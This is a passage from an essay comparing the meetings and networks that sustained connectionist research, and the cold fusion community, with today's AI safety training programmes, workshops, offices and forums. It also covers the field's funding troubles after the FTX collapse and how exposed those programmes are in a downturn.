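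Some of that money might go on visits instead of conferences. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) quotes the abstract of a paper by Catalini and colleagues, who found that cheaper flights led to more long-distance joint work and more novel projects. Good scientists in weak departments benefited most, and many connectionists were in that position. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025), a study of China, found that easier travel made less difference where Chinese and foreign researchers were already writing conference papers together. This suggests that visits and conferences partly replace each other, although a count of conference papers is a crude measure of who had met.

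### Whether people stay

The researchers asked whether meetings changed whom political scientists, biologists and Harvard doctors worked with. These people had jobs and grants, and none of their fields was in trouble. In a slump, it matters more whether people stay in the field at all.

One relevant experiment used a two-day workshop that the American Economic Association runs for women who are assistant professors of economics. Participants discuss their research and careers in small groups with senior economists. The workshop had more applicants than places, so the organisers chose participants by lottery. Campos and colleagues describe it as arguably similar to a small conference.

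*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) compared women who won places at mentoring workshops in a random draw with women who lost. Five years after the first workshop, the winners had about three more publications each. A follow-up with nearly the same title (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) found that the winners were also more likely to have stayed in academia. Nobody made a comparison like this for the connectionist summer schools.

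Two days with the right people can therefore affect a career for years. But economics had plenty of jobs for these women, and much of the advice was about how to get tenure. Such advice can't help when universities have stopped hiring in the subject. The result also doesn't show that the women stayed with a particular research topic, and keeping people on their topic was the main problem for connectionists in the late 1990s.

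There is no causal evidence on several of the other things people credit meetings with:

- No study has compared fields that kept their meetings in a decline with similar fields that lost them, so the effect on a field's survival is unknown.
- No study has measured whether a meeting sustains people's will to continue with unpopular work, or for how long.
- There is very little on whether meetings improve a field's judgement of its own results. Some sociologists think they must. *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* compares learning a science's culture to becoming fluent in a language, which takes time among people who speak it. This is plausible, but the evidence is interviews with physicists.

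The effect of meetings on a field's survival would be very hard to study, because fields rarely collapse and the ones with the most committed members probably keep both their meetings and their researchers.

### Cold fusion

A field can survive without being right, so even a good study of survival would not show whether the field was right. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Most failed, and within about a year most physicists considered the matter closed.

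The people who still believed in cold fusion held their first international conference in Salt Lake City in 1990 and have continued to meet every year or two. The 25th conference was in Szczecin, Poland, in 2023. The sociologist Bart Simon interviewed members of this community for *Undead Science* (2002) and found that they had gone on doing experiments, exchanging results and raising money from companies and private backers long after other scientists had stopped paying attention. He called the field "undead" because the official controversy was over but the research was not. He didn't try to settle whether cold fusion is real.

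Outsiders have re-examined cold fusion more than once. Reviewers for the US Department of Energy concluded in 2004, much as their predecessors had in 1989, that the evidence was not convincing. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette et al., 2019) reports on several years of careful new Google-funded experiments, which found no sign of the effect.

Cold fusion researchers had most of what the connectionists had. They circulated unpublished results, had places to publish, and met people who took them seriously. They also said the mainstream had rejected them unfairly, which was probably partly true. In 2000, it would have been hard to tell the two fields apart by their members' loyalty and the regularity of their meetings alone.

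Connectionism and cold fusion differed in their results. Neural networks had read cheques and won an open contest at NIPS before they came back into favour, and anybody could compare one with a rival method on the same handwritten digits. Cold fusion researchers never had an experiment that a sceptic could run and expect to work. Their conferences may have helped them continue for more than 30 years, though some might have continued anyway, and they came no closer to establishing their claim.

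## The meetings and training programmes of AI safety research up to 2026

AI safety researchers have more places to meet in December 2026 than the connectionists ever had. They have paid training fellowships, workshops timed to coincide with the big machine learning conferences, shared offices in two cities and a busy online forum. Most of these started after 2017, while money and interest were growing, just as NIPS and the connectionist summer schools started during an upswing. Hardly any have been through a decline as long as the connectionists' lean years.

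### From MIRI's workshops to Asilomar

In the 2000s the few people who worried about advanced AI mostly talked online. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began running week-long research workshops in November 2012. A handful of mathematicians and programmers worked on a problem such as how a logical system can reason about its own reliability. MIRI also found staff at the workshops. Nate Soares, then a software engineer at Google, attended one in December 2013, joined the institute in 2014 and was running it a year later. He had already been working through MIRI's reading list, so, like LeCun in 1986, he might well have entered the field without the meeting.

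To reach people who built AI systems, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, invited researchers from universities and companies to a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, along with people who worried about long-term risks. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. By that summer the institute had awarded grants to 37 projects. New money rarely follows a meeting so quickly, but Musk was already an adviser to the institute and may have needed little persuading.

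The institute held a larger conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 percent of them. The conference probably did more to make the subject respectable than to advance research. Meanwhile, researchers were presenting technical work at machine learning conferences, in workshops such as "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML in 2016.

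Training came last. AI Safety Camp started in 2018, and MATS, now the largest research fellowship in the field, in late 2021.

### Three ways to train a researcher

MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor, often someone at an AI company, for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants so far. ARENA is more like a course. Its participants program in pairs for five weeks, learning to build language models, look inside them and test them. AI Safety Camp is online and part-time, and each team works on a project a volunteer proposed.

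| | MATS | ARENA | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | September to December 2026 | May and June 2026 | January to April 2026 |
| Rounds a year | three | two or three | one |
| Place | Berkeley and London | London | online |
| Applicants | about 2,200 (summer 2026) | 571 | unknown |
| Participants | about 120 (summer 2026) | 26 finished | more than 150 planned |
| Support | $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, housing, meals (summer 2027) | housing | about $1,000 for those who need it |

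All three are still running. MATS opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December, ARENA finished its eighth round in June, and AI Safety Camp has been raising money for its twelfth edition.

MATS used a language model to screen out the weakest applicants for summer 2026 and to grade others against fixed criteria. For experimental research, research skill counted for half the score, technical ability for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent, according to MATS. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 got offers, or one in 18 of the original applicants. ARENA was about as selective, though its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another.

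At the summer 2027 rates, stipends and computing for 120 MATS fellows cost about $5.2 million, excluding housing, food and staff. In a fundraising post, Ryan Kidd, who speaks for the programme, describes it as well funded by Coefficient Giving, the field's main grantmaker. AI Safety Camp asked for far less, up to $126,000 to cover basic costs and organisers' salaries for its next edition. For the eleventh edition, the camp's *Funding Case* set out plans for 40 projects, and Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27, each requiring 10 hours of work a week.

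Some smaller programmes try to reach people these three miss. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time programme for people who can't leave a job or a family to go abroad. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems might work together safely, has run a fellowship in Cape Town (see its *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*). It also holds the closest thing to a connectionist summer school, with lectures in the first half and team projects in the second (see its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*).

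### What happens to the graduates

MATS reports that 75 percent of the people who finished its programme before 2026 are working in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded a start-up in the field. Its earlier figure for those working in the field was about 80 percent. The fall could mean that newer graduates are finding it harder to get jobs, or it could come from a change in who answers.

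The boundary of the field is also vague. In a 2024 report, MATS listed three alumni who said they worked on making AI more capable, and one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Someone else could reasonably have counted that person as working on safety.

For *Where do AI Safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay independently looked up 647 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships. Roughly 80 percent were still in the field, though Clay calls the result preliminary. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left AI safety have less reason to mention it. If everyone missing from the sample had left, the true share would be only 27 to 40 percent. It is very unlikely to be that low, but 80 percent is probably too high.

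A more careful source gives a much lower figure for AI Safety Camp. Holton and Yagudin, in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. At 150 participants a year, that would be 8 to 15 people. The camp's organisers paid for the study, and two directors of the firm that did it were former participants, but they published the result in full though it wasn't very flattering.

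MATS picks one applicant in 18 and pays them to do research full-time, while the camp takes people who are trying out the subject on evenings and weekends. The two groups would have looked very different two years later even if neither programme had taught them anything, so the difference in their outcomes does not show that MATS works ten times as well as the camp.

ARENA measures what its participants learn. They rated their skill in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) at 3.0 out of 10 before the course and 6.0 after it, and guessed that covering the whole course alone would have taken nearly ten weeks. But they were judging their own progress, on the last day of a course they had enjoyed. Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end, though all of them had received their offers before the course began.

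None of this shows how many people would have entered the field anyway. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety, went through the published evidence from 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Her main results were:

- None had published a comparison group of any kind.
- Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.
- One gave a full cost per outcome.
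- None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began.

MATS came out as one of the most open programmes. Its alumni survey had a 46 percent response rate, and 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean almost anything. Thirty percent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would often have entered the field anyway, so the programme may be crediting its training with results that come from selecting good participants.

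Her remedy is to compare the last people admitted with those who just missed admission, which nobody did for the connectionist summer schools. MATS has the scores and waiting list needed to do this. Suppose that after 18 months, 75 percent of the last 60 people admitted were in the field, compared with 60 percent of the 60 who came closest to admission. If the programme had no effect, a gap that large would still occur about one time in 13. If the same gap held across three cohorts, which MATS now runs in a year, the chance would be about one in 400. The comparison would not require turning anyone away at random, and most of the outcomes are public.

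Kidd replied that MATS exists to get people into the field faster, which a count of who ends up there would not measure. Thomas-Walters answered that time to a first job is just as easy to compare. An organiser from ML4Good, which runs short training camps, made the better objection that most of the value comes from the best two or three participants, who are never near the cut-off. Crane's work partly supports this, since eight people held together the network she studied. But the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, and a study of applicants near the cut-off would at least show whether 120 places do more good than 60.

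A programme can also place somebody in a job that an equally good person would otherwise have taken. Thomas-Walters found no programme with evidence on this, and such evidence would have to come from employers.

### Workshops and conferences

The nearest equivalent of Snowbird is the series of Alignment Workshops run by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. These are small meetings whose organisers choose the participants. FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that more than 200 people came on 2 and 3 March, compared with about 160 at Snowbird in 1986. A workshop in Seoul followed in July, and *Past Events* lists earlier ones in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco. In five of these seven cities, the workshop took place around the time of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Grossberg and Carpenter did the same in the early 1980s, when they attached their meetings to those of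 bigger societies.

Workshop places are hard to get. One participant in London, whose fellowship accepted fewer than 1 percent of applicants, writes in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that only about 15 percent of the fellows who applied got a place. The participant had three or four one-to-one meetings a day, arranged through an app that listed everyone present. The experiments at Harvard and Scialog suggest this is a sensible use of time, because conversations in very small groups seem to lead to the most joint work.

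Under the rules for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, everything is off the record unless the speaker agrees otherwise. People from AI companies can therefore talk more freely about their companies' unpublished work, but students who didn't get in can't find out what people said.

FAR.AI has also begun to organise meetings for particular groups. It arranged the one-day *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* in September 2026 for academics from Harvard, MIT and other universities, and it plans to hold a policy conference in Brussels on 4 February 2027 (*Alignment Workshop*).

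The more open meetings cover narrower or broader ground:

| Meeting | In 2026 | Who can come | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | Berkeley, 3–7 August | people whose application succeeds | mathematical theory of alignment |
| TAIS | Oxford, 14 May | anyone | technical AI safety |
| IASEAI | Paris, February | anyone, with reviewed papers | safety and ethics together |
| SaTML | Munich, March | anyone, with reviewed papers | security, privacy and reliability of machine learning |

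ILIAD planned its third conference for 150 to 200 people, with free tickets and help with travel for those who needed it (ILIAD's *Announcing ILIADIII*). Participants propose and run their own sessions, so one interested person is enough to get a topic discussed. TAIS, in its third year, is a free one-day meeting that welcomes people with no research experience (AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events*). SaTML, an IEEE conference, has met every year since 2023. IASEAI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held its first conference in 2025.

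Most technical safety papers go to the general conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted a total of 12,319 papers in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2020, by the counts in *Whose Safety?* (2026). Safety researchers publish in the main programmes and organise workshops there, much as Hinton, LeCun and Bengio did after 2007. Organisers are not so hostile to the subject that researchers have to hold satellite meetings instead.

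### Offices and forums

The connectionists had nothing like the shared offices of AI safety. Their nearest parallel was probably the San Diego group of the early 1980s. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) give desks to people from many organisations. Constellation also runs a training programme, the Astra Fellowship, and LISA hosts another, ARENA. ARENA's latest participants rated LISA 9.4 out of 10. Many said that they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner, and being in the building led directly to two hiring processes. Four complained that it had become too crowded to concentrate.

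The field has two linked online forums. LessWrong, which anyone can join, started in 2009, was nearly inactive by 2016, and recovered after a small team rebuilt it. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. Only approved members can post there directly, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. This is rather like having Connectionists and Neuron Digest on the same website. MATS and ARENA both used LessWrong in 2026 to announce places and publish results.

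A single nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong, maintains the Alignment Forum and owns Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue where ILIAD meets. This is efficient, but trouble at Lightcone would affect the forums and the venue at once.

### How many people there are

The newest count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 people working full-time at AI safety organisations. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The total in 2022 was about 400.

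The count is too low for some organisations and too high for others. It lists 10 people at a Berkeley research centre, but somebody who works there put the number at about 18. It lists 25 at a policy institute in Cambridge, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks of advanced AI. It probably missed many people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, where it found only about 90 technical staff in total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. She meant that the number is shockingly small, but a full flight could carry 300 people, which is well above the count's 90.

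The technical side had been growing by about 21 percent a year, which would bring it to between 750 and 800 people by now. If we add some growth in policy and a couple of hundred people missed at companies and universities, a total of 1,500 to 2,000 seems a reasonable guess for December 2026, though it could easily be wrong by several hundred.

Counting authors would make the field look far bigger. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics at major conferences, with 20,690 authors. Most of those people presumably work mainly on something else. Chubin's complaint about Crane's count applies here too.

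On the narrower estimate, AI safety has roughly eight to ten times as many people as connectionism had in 1986 (about 200). It is closer in size to connectionism in early 1988, going by Widrow's rough estimate, when that field had just held its first big conferences and had seven good years ahead. Price put the limit of an invisible college at a hundred people, so AI safety is far too large to be one. If it contains such groups, there must be a dozen or more.

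### What the venues do well

Of the five functions of a meeting or network, AI safety research is strongest at recruiting and training, and may have overdone it. Thomas-Walters quotes Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. That is more people than there are in the whole field. The connectionists trained about 50 students every two or three years.

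Many of the new fellows can't expect a job in AI safety, and some take another fellowship instead. In Clay's data, 21.5 percent of fellows had done at least one other. They tend to follow either a technical route through SPAR, AI Safety Camp, ARENA and MATS, or a policy route through ERA, Talos, IAPS and GovAI. This resembles the circuits Price described. Moving between programmes lets people meet several groups of colleagues, and one commenter compared it to a student doing several internships. But eight of ARENA's 26 participants had worked in AI safety or held a fellowship just before they arrived, so some places in programmes that advertise for newcomers go to people already in the field.

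The field is short of people later in their careers. Żurek thinks it lacks senior researchers who can supervise, experienced managers, people who can build organisations, and grantmakers. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised* similarly argues that programmes select for research ability and leave other jobs short of candidates. MATS has started a track for founders and a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months, which should help a little. But none of the venues does quite what NCAP did, which was to keep the same few dozen established researchers meeting two or three times a year for a decade.

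Researchers outside companies can mostly share unpublished results easily, since a post on LessWrong can reach the whole field in a day. Information that companies keep private spreads through off-the-record workshops and mentors, so researchers without access to either are worse off than one would think from reading the forums.

Safety researchers can publish more easily than the connectionists could, because the biggest conferences accept many safety papers. But safety and ethics researchers are divided. *Mind the Gap!* sorted its papers by vocabulary and found 2,874 that used only safety terms, 2,959 that used only ethics terms, and 609 that used both. Keywords exaggerate the split, since two people can study the same harm under different names. Still, Anderson described the connectionists of 1979 as separated by vocabulary in the same way, and a meeting helped them. IASEAI is the only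 venue discussed here that was designed to bring the safety and ethics groups together.

How well the field judges quality is harder to assess. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community as ethnographers in 2024, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found close-knit networks, shared jargon, and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everybody ends up thinking alike. Reputation is a reasonable guide when people know each other's work well, but a poor one in a field where thousands of newcomers arrive each year and funders have given at least $70 million to training programmes, none of which had a comparison group.

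The field also lacks a clear public test like the one connectionists had in recognizing handwritten digits. Some narrower questions have one, such as whether a method stops a model from giving dangerous answers. But the field as a whole aims to prevent a catastrophe, and Kidd points out that nobody can directly observe a reduction in that risk and that substitute measures may mislead. Researchers still disagree about whether training models on human feedback, one of the field's most widely used techniques, has made things better or worse. The example of cold fusion gives AI safety researchers good reason to want outsiders at their meetings.

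There are only hints that these programmes help sustain people's will to continue. ARENA participants' confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10 over five weeks. One said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". It is also encouraging that 30 percent of MATS alumni would have taken part without pay, though three months unpaid is very different from five years.

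### Berkeley, London and a few employers

Almost all the permanent sites described here are in Berkeley or London. MATS has offices in both, Constellation and Lighthaven are in Berkeley, and LISA and ARENA are in London. Rents are high in both places, and foreigners need visas. People elsewhere have the forums, the online camp and an occasional workshop, which is still much more than LeCun had in Paris in 1980.

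Funding is just as concentrated. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and its technical team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Kidd says it has also evaluated MATS in detail, but it hasn't published the evaluations. The main funder therefore holds the best evidence on the field's largest training programme, and other donors can't use it. The connectionists had less money, but it came from more sources, including the Navy, the Air Force, the Sloan Foundation, several companies and CIFAR.

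One programme, MATS, had trained 446 fellows by the start of 2026. If three-quarters of them are still in AI safety research, they make up about a fifth of the field.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ many of the mentors, who volunteer their time, and hire many of the graduates. In MATS's own 2025 survey of alumni, 32 people said the programme had helped them through research or technical skill, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. A reference from someone at Anthropic helps a lot while Anthropic is hiring. Kidd calls mentors the programme's main client and says that strong ones are much rarer than strong fellows, so a company that told its staff to stop volunteering could shrink MATS even if the programme's budget stayed the same.

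## What happened to AI safety programmes when funding fell after 2022

AI safety research lost a big funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of its charitable fund resigned the same day. Two of the field's best-known programmes, AI Safety Camp and Lightcone, spent the next few years warning that they might have to close, but both were still running in 2026. This episode is only a partial test of a slump, because the field lost money just as the public became fascinated by AI.

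### What FTX had promised

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). Much of that money went to projects unrelated to AI.

*The New York Times* counted more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, so the total is a misleading measure of support for safety research. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. This was still a lot for a field with about 400 full-time people (roughly $75,000 per person).

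After the collapse, the fund's staff told people with unpaid grants that they probably wouldn't get the money, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Groups that had already been paid faced "clawback", in which the people winding up a bankrupt company can reclaim some of its earlier payments for its creditors. Some grantees tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to.

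The largest repayment recorded here came from Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, noted in *Habryka's quick takes* that it had moved to return all $22.5 million it received from FTX in 2022. The charity said it had already secured the money and that its projects wouldn't have to contribute. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was paying. If so, the field's biggest remaining funder covered a good part of the loss. There doesn't seem to be a public total for what AI safety groups lost.

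### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, the part-time online programme, had run partly on FTX money. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* explains that after FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case it had to return the money. In June 2023 it froze a year's salary for its three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the other two, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers. They had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but they could use it only for participants' stipends.

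The organisers asked donors for between $58,000 and $313,000. For the lower sum, two organisers would set up the projects and then leave the teams to work on their own. The higher sum would add a third organiser, more support and stipends. The frozen $255,000 would have paid for four editions at the lower sum, so the threat of clawback hurt this programme at least as much as the loss of future grants.

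The funding appeal *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* appeared in January 2024. One donor had given €5,000, and five more had offered a total of $7,000, to be refunded if the appeal raised less than $28,000.

Readers disagreed about whether the camp deserved saving. One thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason not to support it, and pointed out that all but two of the papers on the camp's list dated from 2021 or earlier. The donor who gave the €5,000, who worked at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, replied that about four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended the camp. Linsefors argued that the camp was for people whom MATS would overlook, or who couldn't stop work to attend MATS.

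This case doesn't show that funding cuts remove the weakest programmes first, and part of the camp's shortfall had little to do with FTX. Someone who had evaluated the camp for two funds was too busy to do it again, and guessed that he wasn't very interested in most of the projects. In early 2023, Open Philanthropy turned down a brief request to replace the FTX money. The camp hadn't applied to Open Philanthropy's regular programmes, because the organisers thought it didn't fit and weren't willing to choose research topics to please a funder. Ellen had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and suspected that this had hurt the camp's chances.

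AI Safety Camp's appeal raised "just enough" to pay two organisers for one more edition, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Since then, the camp has raised money one edition at a time.

| Edition | Held | Money | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | January to April 2024 | $99,000 for stipends, organisers unpaid | 159 participants, two staff |
| 10th | early 2025 | about $103,000 | 405 applications, 32 projects |
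| 11th | January to April 2026 | $45,115 from one appeal, about $21,000 left over, and some matched donations | 27 projects listed |
| 12th | not confirmed | asked for $126,000 to $180,000 | unknown |

AI Safety Camp was short of money when more people than ever wanted to join, with applications for its tenth edition up 65 percent. Ellen writes in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave the camp $30,000 but no main grant. The advisers explained that the fund had about 100 projects to consider, more than it could handle, and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the "rationalist" community around LessWrong.

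The basic plan for the eleventh edition included $30,500 each in pay for Ellen and a new co-organiser, Robert Kralisch. That is a little over four months' pay at the $7,000 a month the camp had budgeted earlier, but planning and running the programme takes from August to April. Linsefors stepped back and later returned to research. Chris Leong, who had taken part twice and valued the camp highly, still thought it should filter its projects more, which is hard for two people to do.

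SFF then offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. By early 2026, AI Safety Camp had used only about $20,000 of this and was asking for donations to claim the rest before the offer ended on 31 March. It is unclear whether the twelfth edition will go ahead.

Ellen's best argument for keeping the camp going is that stopping and restarting would cost more, because the organisers would have taken other jobs and somebody else would have to rebuild it from scratch. He also worked out what near-hibernation would cost, in more detail than most programmes have planned for a slump. With $15,000 in donations and the money left over, two organisers could live on $18,000 each and support ten projects until funding recovered.

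### Lightcone's venue and forum

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven venue, completed its purchase of an old hotel in Berkeley on about 4 November 2022, a week before FTX collapsed, according to a filing in the FTX bankruptcy. One of Tallinn's companies lent it $20 million to buy and renovate the building.

FTX had also given Lightcone about $4 million. Lightcone had spent nearly all of it by then, mostly on its forums and on a shared workplace called the Lightcone Offices, which it later closed. Lightcone Infrastructure says that Constellation and FAR Labs, another shared office in Berkeley, adopted much of the same approach, so this kind of workplace survived.

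In June 2023 Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* that money had been "quite tight since the collapse of FTX", and asked for $3 million to $6 million for the next year. Lightcone was making large cuts and expected to earn about $1 million from renting out its venue. It eventually settled with the FTX estate using $1.7 million from Tallinn and his associates. Most of that was an advance on future SFF grants, so SFF now withholds half of each award to Lightcone until the withheld money totals $1.29 million.

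By November 2024, when Lightcone asked for another $3 million in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it had lost a second funder, Good Ventures. The foundation, which was behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had decided to leave this area of giving. One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers wrote publicly that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. In this case, a donor with plenty of money stopped funding a project that at least some of its staff admired, and goodwill among researchers could not have prevented that.

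Individual donors and SFF made up the difference. In 2025 Lightcone needed $3.1 million in donations and got almost exactly that:

- $0.4 million covered the gap between Lighthaven's costs ($3.6 million) and its income ($3.2 million);
- $1.7 million went on LessWrong and other projects;
- $1 million paid mortgage interest that Lightcone had put off from 2024.

Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026. It told donors that it would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 its page *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, about $57,000 above that minimum and $543,000 short of the goal. The page may leave out money that came by other routes, so the actual total could be higher. LessWrong was still running in early December.

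Renting out its venue, Lighthaven, did more than any single donor to keep Lightcone open. Venue income roughly tripled in two years, mostly from outside organisations that held events there. MATS, for example, ran three early rounds at Lighthaven. But many of these customers depend on AI safety grants, so rent would probably fall along with donations if funding fell across the field.

### Losing money and losing belief

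OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Governments and companies soon took much more interest in AI and its risks. AI safety's full-time workforce nearly tripled in three years. People who lost grants in 2023 had a good chance of finding another funder or a job, and AI Safety Camp had hundreds of applicants, so its organisers knew that people wanted their work.

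"Slump" covers at least four kinds of loss, and the connectionists faced a different mixture.

| What a field can lose | Connectionists, 1969–82 | Connectionists, 1995–2006 | AI safety after November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | scarce in the United States | scarce, as Sutskever remembers it | one large funder gone, others still giving |
| Jobs | mostly in other fields or under other names | hard for students, though leaders had posts | more each year |
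| Outside interest | low | low | rose sharply |
| Belief in the research | most AI researchers thought networks a dead end | most of machine learning preferred other methods | little changed |

In both lean periods, connectionism mainly lost the belief of the scientists best placed to judge it. The loss of money and jobs largely followed from that, as when ARPA chose symbolic AI and Bengio's students feared they would not find jobs. FTX's failure was different, because the accusation that its founder stole from customers gave nobody a reason to think worse of the safety papers it had funded.

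People probably need different things from a meeting after each of the two kinds of loss. After FTX, they needed salaries, and Linsefors and Ellen could keep a programme running for a while by going without pay. In the late 1990s, a connectionist with a secure salary could still benefit from a meeting where knowledgeable people took the work seriously. The survival of AI Safety Camp and Lightcone is therefore fairly good evidence that committed organisers can get through a shortage of money, but almost no evidence about what they would do if applicants stopped coming.

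Outsiders could lose interest in AI safety, or its researchers could stop believing in it, for several reasons. AI progress could stall, making the danger seem remote. The main research methods could fail, or companies could automate much of the research and cut jobs even while money was plentiful. A stall doesn't look likely soon, given how fast capabilities are advancing in December 2026, but a shortage of money is easier to imagine.

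### How exposed the field is now

Share prices can fall while AI keeps improving. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported, largely because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off.

Some of the field's main donors own shares in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune funds Good Ventures, also took part. Supporters of Lightcone have discussed whether Anthropic employees might cover much of Lightcone's budget once they can sell their shares. It isn't clear how much of Tallinn's or Moskovitz's giving depends on these investments. An early investor in Anthropic would probably be far richer than in 2021 even after a severe fall in the company's value.

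If a funder that supplied 60 percent of the field's grants lost a quarter of its wealth and cut its giving in proportion, total grants would fall by 15 percent, which would be painful but not a collapse. The greater worry is that a crash in AI shares could reduce donations, jobs at AI companies, and the time those companies let their staff spend as mentors, all at the same time. FTX's bankruptcy, by contrast, didn't stop Anthropic or Google from hiring safety researchers.

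Lightcone is particularly exposed to Tallinn, who holds its mortgage, funds SFF's grants and helped it settle with FTX. This has helped so far, since Lightcone could postpone a $1 million interest payment in 2024, which an ordinary bank might not have allowed. According to a LessWrong post from June 2026, quoted by the forum commenter CinnasVerses, Lighthaven's operating profit roughly equals its financing costs. The 2025 figures are less favourable, because the venue made roughly $600,000 before paying $1 million in interest. If rental income fell by a third and costs stayed the same, Lightcone would need about $1 million more in donations a year, on top of the $2 million it already struggles to raise.

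Smaller groups have very little in savings. AI Safety Camp had about $21,000 left over when it began raising money for its eleventh edition, and it sought an extra $54,000 for 2026 so that it could plan further ahead. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, asked for $954,800 to pay eight staff and other costs for a year, and warned that it might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. Nothing connects its troubles with FTX, and a group without savings can be in danger even in a good year for funding.

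It is harder to tell how long MATS, FAR.AI or LISA could run without new grants. American charities report their net assets in tax filings, but these usually come out a year or more late and don't show how much of the money is free to spend. MATS would need a large reserve to stay at its present size. At its 2027 rates, three rounds a year as big as the summer 2026 one would cost more than $15 million in stipends and computing alone.

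## Which meetings and networks to keep in a slump

Most AI safety programmes couldn't stay at their present size if grants dried up, so organisers and funders would have to choose what to keep. The main candidates are a small funded network, invitation-only workshops, a selective open conference, a yearly summer school, shared offices, online forums with an archive of papers, and a lasting presence at the big machine learning conferences. The most expensive of these costs more than a hundred times as much per person per day as the cheapest, and some would be very hard to start once a slump had begun.

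### Small networks and closed workshops

NCAP's record is the best argument for a small funded network. Members keep their own jobs, so a funder pays only for meetings and a little research. The same few dozen people meet often enough to know one another's work in detail, so they can catch mistakes that a stranger would miss.

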